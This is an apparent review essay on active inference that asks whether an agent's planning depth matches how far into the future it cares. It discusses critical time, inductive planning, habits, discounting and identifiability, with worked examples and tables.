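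An agent that learned the cycle from the first block of trials reached nearly the best possible reward rate on the other 39 blocks. A hierarchical agent that memorized each block's locations separately did worse when trained on only 20 of the 40 blocks. When trained on all 40, it matched the first agent's average but failed to settle on a solution in three blocks. At the first agent's lower level, there is a preference for a single place about eight moves away, which changes as soon as the agent gets there. The lasting goal of continuing around the cycle appears only at the upper level.

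### Learning events of increasing length

In *From pixels to planning* (2024; peer-reviewed version 2025), Friston, Heins and colleagues introduced a way to build hierarchical models with many levels automatically. They call the resulting models renormalizing generative models, after a technique in physics for describing a system at coarser and coarser scales.

To learn from a film, the algorithm cuts the frames into small blocks, takes them two frames at a time, and reduces each block to a few discrete values. It lists the distinct patterns and records which one follows which. It then groups neighboring blocks and joins successive time steps in pairs. Each distinct result becomes one state at the next level, and that state specifies a starting pattern and the change that follows it. Each repetition of the procedure halves the length of the sequence, so states at higher levels stand for longer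 events.

The algorithm learned a cycle of eight events from a film of a dove in flight. When the model then received only one quarter of the picture, it had filled in the rest correctly by the sixth frame. The algorithm learned eight events of roughly one second each from about eight seconds of birdsong, and the model could string them together into new songs. The algorithm also learned sixteen one-bar events, each lasting 2.24 seconds, from a jazz piano recording.

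The same method can produce an agent that plays simple video games. For a version of Pong, in which a paddle has to return a bouncing ball, Friston, Heins and colleagues generated 21,280 frames of random play and kept 1,024 from stretches that led from one hit to the next without a miss. The algorithm took about 18 seconds on a personal computer to turn these into 233 events, each four time steps long. From nearly all of these events, the agent could reach another hit within 16 events, or 64 time steps. It never missed the ball in 512 frames of play, even though its movements were partly random. In a simplified version of Breakout, where the ball also has to knock out rows of targets, the agent sometimes missed but soon recovered.

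The researchers built these small games themselves and did not compare the agent's scores with those of other methods. Much of the agent's skill also came from the selection of frames, which left almost nothing in the model except successful play. Friston, Heins and colleagues call such models brittle because they cannot recognize events missing from their training data. They compare the agent to a cyclist who rides well from the usual starting position but doesn't know how to continue after a fall. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (2025) applies the same kind of model to a small arcade game and uses punishments as well as rewards to decide which transitions to keep.

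### When a slow level extends planning

The birdsong model covers several seconds, but it has no actions and therefore no planning depth. An agent that acts can also have slow states. The simulated reader's belief about the sentence lasts for the whole trial, about three and a half seconds, and helps the reader predict the next word, but none of the reader's policies can change the sentence. At each level, its policies differ only in the next action, a single look or a single word, so its plans cover much less time than its model does.

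Suppose a forager's model has a slow level with two states, summer and winter. The season affects where food is likely to be this afternoon, so the forager needs the slow level to choose well today. But it can't change the season, and every plan it compares lasts an hour. Its model therefore extends over months, although its plans do not. Now suppose the forager can also store food, and the slow level includes a state for the size of the store, which its actions affect. If it compares policies by how full the store will be in winter, its planning does extend months ahead.

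The same distinction appears in robotics. In *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference With a Temporally Hierarchical World Model*, Fujii and Murata (2025) trained a robot arm to move balls between a dish, a pot and a pan. The robot's world model has fast and slow states, but the robot's actions feed directly into only the fast ones. The slow states help the robot keep track of the scene, but on their own they don't let it compare long plans quickly.

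Fujii and Murata therefore added two more networks. One compresses a sequence of movements into a single abstract action, such as moving an object from the dish to the pan. The other predicts which slow state will follow each abstract action. The robot calculates the expected free energy of every abstract action and carries out the one with the lowest. It succeeded at a high rate across a range of tasks and switched to exploring when it was uncertain, as it could be when a lid hid the contents of the pot. The slow level became useful for planning once the robot could predict how its actions would change the slow state.

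| Model | What the slow level represents | What the agent chooses at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Birdsong | Events of about one second | Nothing |
| Simulated reader | The sentence and the current word | Whether to read the next word or answer |
| Robot arm | Slow changes in the scene | One abstract action at a time |
| Grid with five rooms | The current room | A route through several rooms |
| Pong | Events of four time steps | A path to the next hit, usually within 16 events |

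The horizon premise, that the reach of the model fixes how far ahead the agent plans, therefore fails for some hierarchical models. Their reach only sets an upper limit. The actual planning depth depends on whether the slow states change differently under different actions, and on how many of those changes the agent compares before it acts. The Pong agent shows that planning depth depends little on the model's timescales. The algorithm learned its four-step events by the same procedure it used for film and birdsong, and they became steps in a plan only when the researchers added the assumption that the agent controls which event comes next.

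## Ranking kinds of agent by temporal depth

Several authors use temporal depth to sort living things into kinds, although the reach of an agent's model only sets an upper limit on how far ahead it plans. In the essay that the foresight premise comes from, Friston contrasts a virus with a vegan. Both keep returning to a limited range of states, so on his account both minimize surprise and in that sense perform inference. But only the vegan has a model with "temporal thickness", which covers some of the past and future as well as the present. The vegan can use this model to simulate the results of different actions and choose the action with the least surprising outcome. Friston calls systems with such models agents, and he proposes that they are conscious and that viruses are not.

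He suggests that a system's thickness shows in how long it takes to return to the same state. He drinks a latte in the park every morning and goes to midnight mass every Christmas, whereas a virus is unlikely to last a year. But a long cycle doesn't require a model of the future, since Halley's comet has no such model and returns about every 76 years.

Friston bases the link with consciousness partly on clinical evidence. People with reduced consciousness respond only by reflex, if at all, and he takes reflexes to deal only with the here and now. He adds that thickness rises and falls with waking and sleep. Thickness would then describe an individual's present condition as much as its species, and a vegan in dreamless sleep could rank with the virus. The clinical pattern also fits other explanations, since much else in the brain changes when people lose consciousness. In *Bayesian theories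 of consciousness*, Rorot (2021) reviewed nine accounts based on active inference and related theories. Rorot argues that they share an emphasis on the model's complexity and on precision, the confidence it assigns to its signals and hypotheses. Temporal depth has a role in some of them. In one, people can report an experience only after a sufficiently slow level of the model has integrated it.

### Critical time

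How far ahead would a creature's model have to reach? Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020), in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, answer with a quantity they call critical time. If we checked on an animal at random moments over a long period, we would find it in some states often and in others almost never. These long-run frequencies form its steady-state distribution. Now suppose we know exactly what state the animal is in. We can predict its state a minute from now quite precisely, but for some later date our prediction will be no better than the long-run frequencies. The critical time is how long it takes to reach that point, when

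D[q_t ‖ p] ≈ 0.

Here q_t is the distribution over states predicted for time t from the starting state and the actions that follow, p is the steady-state distribution, and D is the KL divergence between them.

Friston's monograph *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) sets out the technical groundwork. One of its simulations tracks a similar divergence in a "soup" of particles, some of which gather into a small virus-like body. Little of the divergence remained after about five seconds.

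Friston and colleagues then connect critical time with planning. Once the predicted distribution has returned to the steady state, they can relate the probability of a course of action to its expected free energy. A creature that responds adaptively to its surroundings will therefore look as if it chooses actions by their expected free energy, using a model that extends at least as far as the critical time. A shallow model is enough for creatures with a short critical time, such as a protozoan or the sea slug *Aplysia*, which withdraws its gill by reflex. These creatures quickly "forget" their starting state. Creatures with a long critical time, such as "politicians and pontiffs", remember it for longer and look as if they are pursuing long-term plans.

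### A bead in thick fluid

A system with no plans at all can have a long critical time. Suppose a weak spring pulls a microscopic bead toward a fixed point through thick fluid, while the fluid's molecules jostle it at random. The standard model of this motion is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process,

dx = −(x/τ) dt + random jolts,

where x is the bead's distance from the fixed point. The time constant τ equals the drag of the fluid divided by the stiffness of the spring. In the long run, the bead's position follows a bell curve centered on the fixed point. If we release it three standard deviations out, its divergence from that curve after a time t is

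D(t) = ½[8r − ln(1 − r)], where r = e^(−2t/τ).

The table gives the result in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

| Time since release | Expected distance from the center, in standard deviations | Divergence from steady state |
|---|---|---|
| ½ time constant | 1.82 | 1.70 nats |
| 1 time constant | 1.10 | 0.61 nats |
| 2 time constants | 0.41 | 0.08 nats |
| 3 time constants | 0.15 | 0.011 nats |

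The divergence never reaches exactly zero, so the critical time depends on the cutoff below which we ignore it. The critical time is 3.1 time constants with a cutoff of 0.01 nats, and 4.2 with a cutoff of 0.001 nats.

The bead's critical time depends on the fluid. Glycerol is roughly a thousand times as viscous as water, so if the time constant is one second in water, the critical time is about three seconds in water and about 50 minutes in glycerol. At the same temperature, the bead's steady-state distribution is the same in both fluids. The bead's starting point affects its position for much longer in glycerol, but the bead has no plan and wouldn't look to an observer as if it had one. Its appearance matters because Friston and colleagues claim only that systems with long critical times *look* as if they plan.

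The bead is passive and their argument concerns creatures that act, but the same problem arises with a thermostat, which acts by switching on a heater. If we put the same thermostat and heater in a wooden cabin and then in a stone church, the critical time will be longer in the church, because its walls slow the return to its usual temperature after a cold night.

Planning can even shorten the critical time. If two hikers are lost in the same storm and only one works out a route, that hiker could be home by evening while the other wanders for two days.

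The critical time also does not set a minimum for planning depth in practice. The simulated rat in the eight-by-eight maze needed at least eight moves to return to its usual distribution, but planning four moves ahead was enough. Critical time measures how slowly a system loses the effects of its starting state, and this slowness can come from viscous fluid or stone walls as well as from planning.

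### One future or several

Friston and colleagues qualify their proposal later in the same paper. Any model of how things change over time has some temporal depth, they write, including the model one could ascribe to a thermostat. Shallow and deep models therefore differ only in degree. They suggest it may be better to distinguish models with a single path into the future from models with several, depending on what the agent does. Only an agent with the second kind of model has to choose a path.

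Two simulations in the paper illustrate the contrast. In one, an arm produces something like handwriting. The agent's model cycles through a series of locations that attract the finger in turn, and reflexes move the arm to match the movements the model predicts. The agent makes many strokes without ever considering an alternative. In the other, an agent looks at a picture of a face to work out whether it is upright, upside down or rotated. Before each eye movement, it scores the places it could look by their expected free energy, and it gradually becomes confident that the face is upright.

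The eye-movement agent only looks one glance ahead, and its whole task involves eight glances. It still belongs with the planners, while the writing arm does not, however long the text. This distinction handles the bead and the church correctly because neither compares alternatives. It also changes what depth is supposed to show. An agent that compares two actions one step ahead falls on the same side of the line as one that plans 80 steps, so the line separates planners from non-planners but does not rank planners by how far they look. (A later scheme divides behavior into reactive, sentient and intentional kinds.)

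### Counterfactual inference as the mark of cognition

In *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) draw a similar line to mark where cognition begins. They describe three imaginary creatures loosely based on the bacterium *E. coli*.

The simplest creature expects to be surrounded by nutrients and tumbles when conditions get worse. Because it keeps no record of longer trends, a chance dip in its readings can make it tumble out of a good feeding area. Corcoran and colleagues describe it as "locked in a perpetual present".

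A more elaborate creature has nested levels and an internal clock. Its surroundings get colder and more viscous at night, so swimming takes more energy. It learns that it uses a lot of energy during one phase of its clock whatever it does, so it moves its energy-intensive chemistry to the warmer hours. It starts up at the usual time even on an unusually cold morning, treating the cold as temporary. This is allostasis, which prepares for a need before it arises, whereas homeostasis corrects a disturbance after it occurs. But the creature adapts slowly to sudden change, such as a move from a European winter to an Australian summer.

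The remaining creature can simulate what it would sense if it acted differently or if the world were different. Suppose strong sunlight dries up the nutrients. The creature can imagine tumbling in a sunny world and in a shady one, and judge which is more like its surroundings. If it is in the shade, it may put up with declining nutrients and risk a tumble only when it is running out of food. It can also act simply to find out which world it is in.

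Corcoran and colleagues say that only this last creature is cognitive. They call the reach of nested levels "parametric depth" and reserve "temporal depth" for the ability to evaluate possible courses of action. A single scale of depth would be misleading, because the creature with a clock prepares for events many hours away without comparing alternatives, while the cognitive creature might compare only its next few seconds of swimming.

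Corcoran and colleagues respond to the worry that this criterion excludes too many animals by saying that it is formal, and that many animals probably meet it in a much poorer form than humans do. It does not rule out bacteria in advance either. If experiments showed that *E. coli* seeks out information to plan later movements, that would be strong evidence that it is cognitive. The behavior would not count as such evidence if simpler learning or the combining of several signals explained it.

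They also consider matching their three creatures to groups of real organisms, with bacteria at the bottom, reptiles or fish in the middle, and rodents, crows and primates at the top. They reject this because real bacteria are too capable. Perhaps no living thing is as simple as the creature without a clock, since even *E. coli* combines several kinds of sensory information, adjusts its behavior to the context and shows signs of a daily rhythm.

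Other researchers use the terms "minimal cognition" or "proto-cognition" for bacteria and plants. Corcoran and colleagues object that these terms leave it unclear whether such organisms have a little cognition or none. They accept that their boundary could be wrong, and say that if sophisticated thought emerges as nested regulation becomes more powerful, it would be better to treat cognition as a matter of degree along a single dimension. Experiments can help show which organisms compare possible futures, but whether to call that ability "cognition" is partly a decision about how to use the word.

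### Planners and evolution

Evolution is a useful test for any ranking by time, because a measure based only on timescale would put it far above any human planner. It has run for billions of years and produced organisms that suit their surroundings well. Some theorists describe it mathematically as inference, in which each type of organism is a hypothesis about what can survive in a given place and natural selection favors the hypotheses with the most evidence.

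In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) propose using temporal depth to distinguish the two. They build on the biologist Ernst Mayr, who distinguished several meanings of "goal-directed". A cup of tea cools to room temperature because of physical laws, whereas lionesses act on purpose when one group attacks while another blocks the prey's escape. Beni and Friston place evolution with the cooling tea. One can describe both as minimizing free energy, but neither includes a model of what would happen under different actions. Someone who adds milk to hot tea has such a model, since they expect the milk to make it drinkable.

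The tea example also shows that this distinction does not depend on duration, since the tea may take half an hour to cool while the drinker thinks only a minute ahead.

Beni and Friston take a formal version of the distinction from Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*. That paper uses "particle" for anything with a boundary between its inside and its outside, and separates ordinary particles from "strange" ones. A strange particle's actions do not directly affect its internal states, so they are hidden causes of what it senses. The particle can therefore be described as inferring its own actions, which gives it the appearance of agency.

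Beni and Friston consider the reply that natural selection also has a kind of foresight, because it favors variants that will do well later. They answer that evolution lacks temporal depth, but this assumes the point in dispute. Friston gives a better reason in an earlier essay. Evolution selects among organisms that exist, while a planner selects among futures it has simulated internally, so the planner can reject a bad plan without carrying it out.

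The proposal also bears on Levin's cognitive light cone. Beni and Friston accept that goal-directedness occurs at many scales, but they doubt that cells organizing themselves into a tissue show the same kind of agency as a person. They think a nested structure lacks that kind of agency unless at least some of its levels can represent the results of alternative actions. By this test, Levin's organ-repairing cells would in one sense have goals that span a century, but they would have no planning depth.

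### Having a model or only fitting one

All these rankings assume that a system's generative model belongs to the system, but critics respond that an observer may simply have ascribed it. The usual example is the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) explains that the engine's flywheel turns a spindle with two metal balls attached. When the wheel speeds up, the balls swing outward and close the steam valve, which slows the wheel. The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that a system can regulate something without representing it. A computer doing the same job would begin by measuring the speed, but the governor contains no symbol for speed.

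An observer can nevertheless describe the governor as performing inference. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) responds by distinguishing being a model from having one. From outside, we can treat the governor as a model of its surroundings, but it doesn't use a model to do anything. Brains that make predictions and correct them are better described as having models. The commentary suggests that this difference may matter for imagination, voluntary action and thinking about what might have been.

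Proponents of the theory concede much of the objection. Friston and colleagues note that one could credit a lectern with the belief that the best way to persist is to do nothing. They distinguish systems that behave only as if they computed with beliefs, systems that we understand better by treating them as computing, and systems that also represent things. They leave it to a theory of computation to say exactly where merely "as if" computation ends. Corcoran and colleagues likewise warn that a system may fit a free-energy description without calculating free energy. Rorot goes further and regards the free energy principle, the general theory behind active inference, as a framework for building models. Some claims that brains really minimize free energy rest on specific theories of how neurons work, but Rorot thinks such claims generally do not survive scrutiny.

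The dispute affects temporal depth because observers can often fit models of different depths to the same behavior. When the creature with a clock becomes active before dawn, we could say that it is planning for a warm morning, or that its clock has reached a certain phase. If nothing favors one description over the other, a ranking by depth ranks our descriptions rather than the creatures.

The commentary on Markov blankets offers a way to choose, since it holds that we are justified in saying a system has a model if that hypothesis leads to new, testable predictions. Suppose we reverse day and night for the creature with a clock and for the one that compares futures. The clock creature should keep to its old schedule for some time, while the other might change its behavior as soon as it noticed the light. A quick change would not be conclusive, because a fixed rule linking activity to light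 would also produce it. A better test would put the creature in a situation for which it had no ready-made response, though the experimenter would still face the wider problem of inferring a model from choices.

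## Why planning far and caring far can come apart

Even if we knew which generative model an agent has and how many steps ahead it plans, we would need the concern premise, that what an agent plans for is what it cares about, to infer how far ahead it cares. Together with the other premises, it implies that planning depth always matches the horizon of concern, but in practice either can exceed the other. Some agents reliably reach goals well beyond the last step they evaluate, and others evaluate steps at which they have nothing to gain or lose.

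### Preferences for steps along the way

The waiting task has a small reward at step 1 and a large one at step 3. Giving the agent a log preference of 3 for still waiting at step 2 is enough to show the problem.

| Agent | Total for the small reward | Total for waiting | Probability of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans two steps | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Plans three steps | 1 | 3 | 0.88 |
| Plans two steps and prefers still waiting at step 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.88 |

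The last two agents wait with the same probability. The first plans three steps ahead and takes the large reward into account. The second plans only as far as the step before the reward, and likes that step as much as the first agent likes the reward. Their choices would differ only if the task changed. If both knew that the large reward was gone, the first would wait with probability 0.27, while the second would still wait with probability 0.88.

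Modelers can supply such preferences by hand, which Torresan and colleagues call goal shaping. They gave some agents a separate preference distribution for each time step, so that the preferences marked out a route. The agents had to cross a three-by-three grid from corner to corner in four moves, without knowing at first what their actions did. They planned four moves ahead and compared 256 policies, six of which reached the goal. All ten agents with strong preferences for intermediate squares succeeded in every episode from the eighth onward. Among agents without intermediate preferences, the success rate dropped sharply around episode 50, then recovered to at least 60% in most episodes. The intermediate preferences therefore made success quicker and more reliable. In the waiting task, such preferences make up for a short horizon, but here all the agents already planned far enough to reach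 the goal.

An agent can also work out such preferences for itself. In *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024), an agent explores until it has learned which states follow which, and then receives a target, such as food in a maze. At first only the food has a high value, but the agent passes value back through its model, round by round. Each location takes on part of the value of the best location it leads to, and the share is smaller if the route is long or the move is unlikely to succeed. Eventually locations all along the route to the food have gained value, and the agent turns these values into preferences. When it acts, it computes expected free energy only for the next step. The paper describes such agents as "stuck in time" because they do not simulate possible futures.

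Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues describe an earlier "hybrid horizon" method that adds a long-run value term to an expected free energy covering only the next step. Such an agent looks one step ahead for what it might learn but much further ahead for preferred outcomes, so no single planning depth describes it.

### Working backward from an intended state

Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, give an agent a distant goal without making it search far forward. They call the method inductive planning. The goal is an intended state, a hidden state that the agent assumes it will eventually reach. To choose a move, the agent works backward from there:

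1. It makes a yes-or-no table of which states can follow which under at least one action, leaving out transitions with negligible probability.
2. It starts a list with the intended state and adds every state from which one action can lead there.
3. It adds every state from which one action can lead to a state already on the list, and repeats this until the list includes its present state. The number of rounds is the length of the shortest route.
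4. It goes back to the list as it stood one round earlier. From those states it can still reach the goal on schedule. It treats all other states as dead ends for the next move.
5. It adds a large cost, H, to any action likely to lead to a dead end, and chooses by a softmax of −G − H, where the expected free energy G covers only the next step.

The agent repeats the procedure after every move. Suppose four rooms, A to D, are in a row, with a closet that opens off A. An agent in A intends to reach D. Its list begins with D, and successive rounds add C, B and A, so D is three moves away. Before the last round, the list contained only B, C and D, so the agent penalizes entering the closet or staying in A. It moves to B without comparing any three-move plans.

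The backward search takes little computation because it uses only yes-or-no logic, but the agent needs a precise goal and reliable knowledge of what leads to what. Friston and colleagues accept that, by their definition, a baby cannot act intentionally, because its model of hidden states is not precise enough.

They tested the method on three tasks. The first was a version of Pong based on a 2022 experiment in which neurons grown in a dish learned to return a ball and received unpredictable stimulation when they missed. The simulated agent began with no knowledge of the game and no preference for hitting the ball. It learned that misses led to noise and avoided them because they were ambiguous. In a box five units wide and six high, it reached rallies of up to seven hits within about two simulated minutes. When the box was eight wide and four high, the paddle had further to travel in less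 time, and the longest rally was four hits. The researchers then made hitting the ball an intended state. In the wider box, the agent now had rallies of four to six hits after about a minute and played fluently after about three.

In a maze, the agent explored for 256 steps and then received a target about 20 steps away, within the 32 steps its backward search could cover. It also disliked certain squares. When the dislike was mild, it took a shortcut across one of them, but when it was stronger, the agent left those squares out of its table of possible moves and found a route that avoided them all.

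The clearest comparison uses a version of the Tower of Hanoi in which the player moves four colored balls between three pillars to match a target arrangement. Two agents attempted the same 100 problems, with up to 12 moves per problem, and both evaluated only their next move. The agent without an intended state solved problems that needed four moves or fewer, because it could work toward arrangements that looked like the target. The agent with an intended state solved all 100, including some that needed eight moves or more.

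If planning depth is the number of future steps whose outcomes an agent scores, both agents have a depth of one, yet one of them reaches much more distant goals. One could reasonably object that inductive planning is deep, because its backward search in the Tower of Hanoi can cover 64 moves. If planning depth includes every future step that enters the calculation, inductive planning is a form of deep planning that takes little compute, much like backward dynamic programming, and this example doesn't refute the premise. The premise is harder to defend against the agent that is "stuck in time", which finishes its long calculation before it chooses anything.

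Later models have used the same method. Friston and colleagues used it in *From pixels to planning* to steer the Pong agent toward its next hit. Van de Maele and colleagues used a graded version for their maze agent, in which the penalty for a state depends on its distance from the goal.

### Reactive, sentient and intentional behavior

*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* also divides behavior into three kinds, according to what determines the agent's choice.

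| Kind of behavior | What determines the choice | Tentative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | A fixed response or set point, with no prediction of consequences | Thermostats |
| Sentient | The predicted sensory consequences of each action (a softmax of −G) | Insects, neurons in a dish |
| Intentional | Predicted consequences, limited by an intended hidden state (a softmax of −G − H) | Mammals |

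"Sentient" here is a technical term that does not imply feelings, though other scientists objected when researchers applied it to cells in a dish. The examples are suggestions, and the simulations do not test them on insects or mammals. The argument that the cultured neurons lacked intentions is that they never played as fluently as the agent with an intended state. But they might also have played poorly because they had learned the game badly.

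The division between sentient and intentional agents does not depend on planning depth. In the Tower of Hanoi, both agents evaluate the same number of future steps, but only the intentional agent has an intended state. By the same definitions, an agent that searched 80 steps ahead for outcomes it preferred would still be sentient but not intentional.

### Habits

Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo (2019), in *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*, simulated a rat that gradually stops planning. The rat makes four moves through a maze with two successive forks to reach a reward at one of four ends. At first, it compares 17 policies up to the end of the trial and caches (stores for reuse) the probability it gives to each. Once a stored policy has a probability above 0.9, the rat carries it out without planning.

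Habit began to replace planning around the fifth trial. At trial 21, the researchers moved the reward. The rat kept going to the old location for a few trials, became uncertain and started planning again. By about trial 30 it was forming a new habit.

Once the rat has learned the way and acts from habit, its planning depth falls from four moves to zero, but the reward is still four moves away and the rat prefers it as strongly as before. Planning depth therefore doesn't measure the rat's concern for the reward.

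In another version, the rat works out where it is and starts to plan before it consults its memory. The last move of the trial becomes habitual first, followed later by earlier ones. An agent's planning depth can therefore change from one move to the next while its goal stays the same.

Stored policies work only as long as the maze and the rat's preferences stay the same. Psychologists use this fact to test for habits. They train an animal to press a lever for food, let it eat as much of that food as it wants, and then give it access to the lever again. If it keeps pressing, the pressing no longer depends on whether it wants the food. A habit can outlast the concern that produced it, just as the two-step agent keeps waiting after the large reward has gone. The simulated rat, however, returns to planning when its habit stops producing rewards.

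### Plans with nothing at stake

An agent can also plan far ahead without caring what happens. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, simulated a frozen lake of nine squares, with a Frisbee on one square and a hole in another. An agent scored 100 for reaching the Frisbee, and an episode could last up to 15 moves. One agent preferred the Frisbee to the hole by 8 units of log preference and scored 99.88 on average. A second agent had the same kind of model and also evaluated sequences of moves, but had no preference among outcomes. It scored 50.03 because it reached the hole as often as the Frisbee.

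This agent had flat preferences, so it chose only by how much it expected to learn. The two endings were equally good for it because finding either the hole or the Frisbee shows where the other one is. After it had learned the layout, it had almost nothing left to find out, and its behavior became aimless.

The horizon of concern depends on preferences among outcomes, and this agent has none at any step. Its curiosity is a kind of concern only in the everyday sense that it explores as if it wanted to know something.

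Preferences can also be flat at later steps only. A tenant moving out in the spring may know that the roof will leak next winter and which repairs would prevent it, but not care whether it leaks.

### Discounting

So far, an outcome has either counted in full or not at all. The usual form of discounting instead multiplies its value by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. In the waiting task, the large reward comes two steps after the small one, so its log preference of 3 is multiplied by γ².

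| Rule | Weight of the large reward | Total for waiting | Probability of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans three steps, no discounting | 1 | 3 | 0.88 |
| Plans three steps, γ = 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.43 | 0.81 |
| Plans three steps, γ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Plans two steps | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

A strong enough preference can outweigh a discount. With γ = 0.5, raising the log preference for the large reward from 3 to 5 increases the probability of waiting from 0.44 to 0.56. An agent that plans only two steps will not respond to any such increase.

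Researchers often summarize a discount factor γ by its effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), as *POMRL* (2022) does. This gives 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99, but the agent also cares about outcomes beyond that horizon. With γ = 0.9, an outcome ten steps away has 35% of its full weight, and one fifty steps away has about 0.5%. Because the weight never reaches zero, the agent's horizon of concern is technically infinite, and it is more useful to measure how quickly its concern fades.

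Gradual discounting and a fixed horizon are formally linked. *A Variational Perturbative Approach to Planning in Graph-based Markov Decision Processes* (2019) derives discounting from uncertainty about when the task will end. If every step has a 10% chance of being the last, an outcome k steps away is weighted by 0.9^k, the probability that the task continues that long. A fixed horizon is the case where the agent is certain which step is the last. On this reading, an agent discounts a late outcome because it may never get that far, and it need not care less about the outcome itself.

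Discounting can also come from poor foresight. Sajid and colleagues argue that active inference agents discount the future naturally, because their predictions become less precise the further ahead they look. *Memory shapes time perception and intertemporal choices* (2016) similarly derives discount functions from an agent's limited capacity to predict the future.

An agent may discount the future more steeply when planning so that it does better in the long run. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes work by Jiang and colleagues on agents that plan with a learned, imperfect model. They distinguish the discount factor used for planning from the one used to evaluate the results. A smaller planning factor can give better results because errors in the model affect long plans more, and the best planning factor rises as the model improves. In this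 case, the evaluation factor is a better guide to how far the agent cares, although the agent doesn't plan with it.

*Reward Tweaking* (2020) keeps the steep discount and changes the rewards. The agent learns substitute rewards that lead it toward a high undiscounted total even though it plans over a short effective horizon. In one simulated control task, the standard algorithm failed when γ was above 0.99. At 0.99, learned rewards raised its average score from about 3,200 to about 3,400.

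Discounting can also make a distant goal hard for an agent to detect. Rangarajan and Rao found that their agent without a hierarchy did worse in a continuous maze as routes got longer, because differences in stored value became too small to guide it. Their hierarchical agent reached every goal.

Although the weights fade smoothly, behavior can change abruptly. Cooper and Velasquez (2026) add a discount factor, γ, to expected free energy in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*. In one of their tasks, an agent must find the best of four options, which gives a reward of 10 while the others give 1. It can inspect options before it chooses, but each inspection carries a penalty of 0.5 and is right only 80% of the time. With γ at 0.90 or 0.95, the agent made about two inspections and chose correctly about 60% of the time. With γ at 0.99, it made about five and chose correctly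 85.6% of the time, almost as often as without discounting.

Cooper and Velasquez explain that a low γ makes the effective horizon shorter than the number of inspections the agent needs. But at γ = 0.95 that horizon is 20 steps, and five inspections are enough. A more likely explanation is that each inspection delays the payoff and so reduces its discounted value. The agent expects a payoff of about 9, so at γ = 0.95 each further inspection reduces that value by about 0.45, which nearly doubles what the agent loses by inspecting. At γ = 0.99 the reduction is only 0.09. The effective horizon is therefore a poor guide even to what this agent will do within its next five steps.

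### Caring about what is out of reach

Doctor and colleagues draw one light cone for the states an agent could reach and another for the states it cares about. Physical laws limit only the first. An agent can care about states too distant in space or time for any contact, and it can be indifferent to many states it could reach. Their most extreme example is the Bodhisattva of Mahayana Buddhism, who vows to seek awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings throughout space and time, though no one could plan that far ahead in any detail.

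Active inference can represent a preference about something the agent cannot influence, but the preference will not affect what the agent does. Suppose a retired engineer hopes that a spacecraft will arrive safely in forty years. If nothing she does can affect the arrival, a safe arrival is equally likely under all her policies, so it adds the same amount to each policy's score. A softmax depends only on differences between scores, so this amount cancels out. In the waiting task, adding 10 to both totals would leave the probability of waiting at 0.88. Extending the engineer's planning depth by forty years would therefore not change her choices.

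Doctor and colleagues also say that agents care about what they spend energy trying to achieve. The Bodhisattva's vow meets this test because it guides conduct, even if its fulfillment is endlessly remote, but the engineer's hope does not. If we count her hope as concern anyway, we can't find its extent by watching what she does. The published light cones are only rough guides, because a dog's concern extends at most two weeks and several miles in Levin's 2019 paper, but two months and 100 miles in the 2022 paper.

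### Whether learned values save the proposal

A defender of the proposal can reply that we have been looking at the wrong part of the model. In active inference, preferences and intended states are prior probabilities, so they belong to the generative model. Friston and colleagues treat an intended state as a prior over where the agent will finish, the counterpart of its prior over where it starts. They add that an agent could learn its intended states from experience, so that planning becomes habitual. An agent that acts for a distant goal would then always have something in its model directing it there, even if it scores only the next step.

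This reply works well for inductive planning, because anyone who has the intended state and the table of possible moves can repeat the backward search and count the rounds. In an example from the 2023 paper, the agent is 12 steps from its target.

It is harder to tell how far an agent cares when its values are learned. Suppose an agent has a stored value of 3 for some state, which it learned with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. That value could come from a reward of 3.3 one step later or a reward of 24.7 twenty steps later, or the agent might simply like being in that state. To distinguish these cases, we would have to know how the agent acquired the value, and the model need not include that history.

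The reply also weakens a contrast that active inference researchers draw with reinforcement learning. According to *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), planning in active inference depends on beliefs about states rather than on a value function, which assigns a value to each state directly. But an agent comes closer to using a value function as the modeler writes more long-term value into its preferences.

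Even where the reply succeeds, it requires giving up the claim that planning depth alone determines how far an agent cares. The two agents on the frozen lake could plan equally far ahead and differed only in their preferences. We can still say that the whole generative model determines which future outcomes an agent acts to bring about, but this is nearly true by definition once the model includes everything the agent wants.

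Planning depth still affects how an agent responds to news about the future. A stored preference, intention or habit can make an agent act for the sake of an outcome far beyond the steps it evaluates. But if the agent hears that the outcome is no longer available, it can take this into account before acting only if its planning reaches that far or something else updates that preference, intention or habit.

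## Whether planning depth can be identified from behavior

A modeler sets a simulated agent's planning depth, but a researcher studying an animal or a person usually has to infer it from choices alone. A quantity is identifiable if only one value would fit an unlimited supply of the kind of data available. Planning depth is not identifiable from choices in a single task, because preferences, beliefs and randomness also affect those choices. An experimenter can narrow the possibilities by changing the task if some of these other influences stay fixed.

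### Two agents that make the same choices

In the waiting task, an agent can take a small reward at step 1 or wait for a large one at step 3. Suppose a short-sighted agent plans two steps ahead and has a log preference of 3 for the large reward. An indifferent agent plans three steps ahead but has a log preference of 0 for it, the same as for no reward. Both have a log preference of 1 for the small reward. For both agents, taking the small reward scores 1 and waiting scores 0, so both take the small reward with probability 0.73, and repeated observations of this choice cannot distinguish them.

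Now move the large reward to step 2, which both agents can foresee.

| Agent | Probability of waiting, large reward at step 3 | Probability of waiting, large reward at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (plans two steps, log preference 3) | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Indifferent (plans three steps, log preference 0) | 0.27 | 0.27 |

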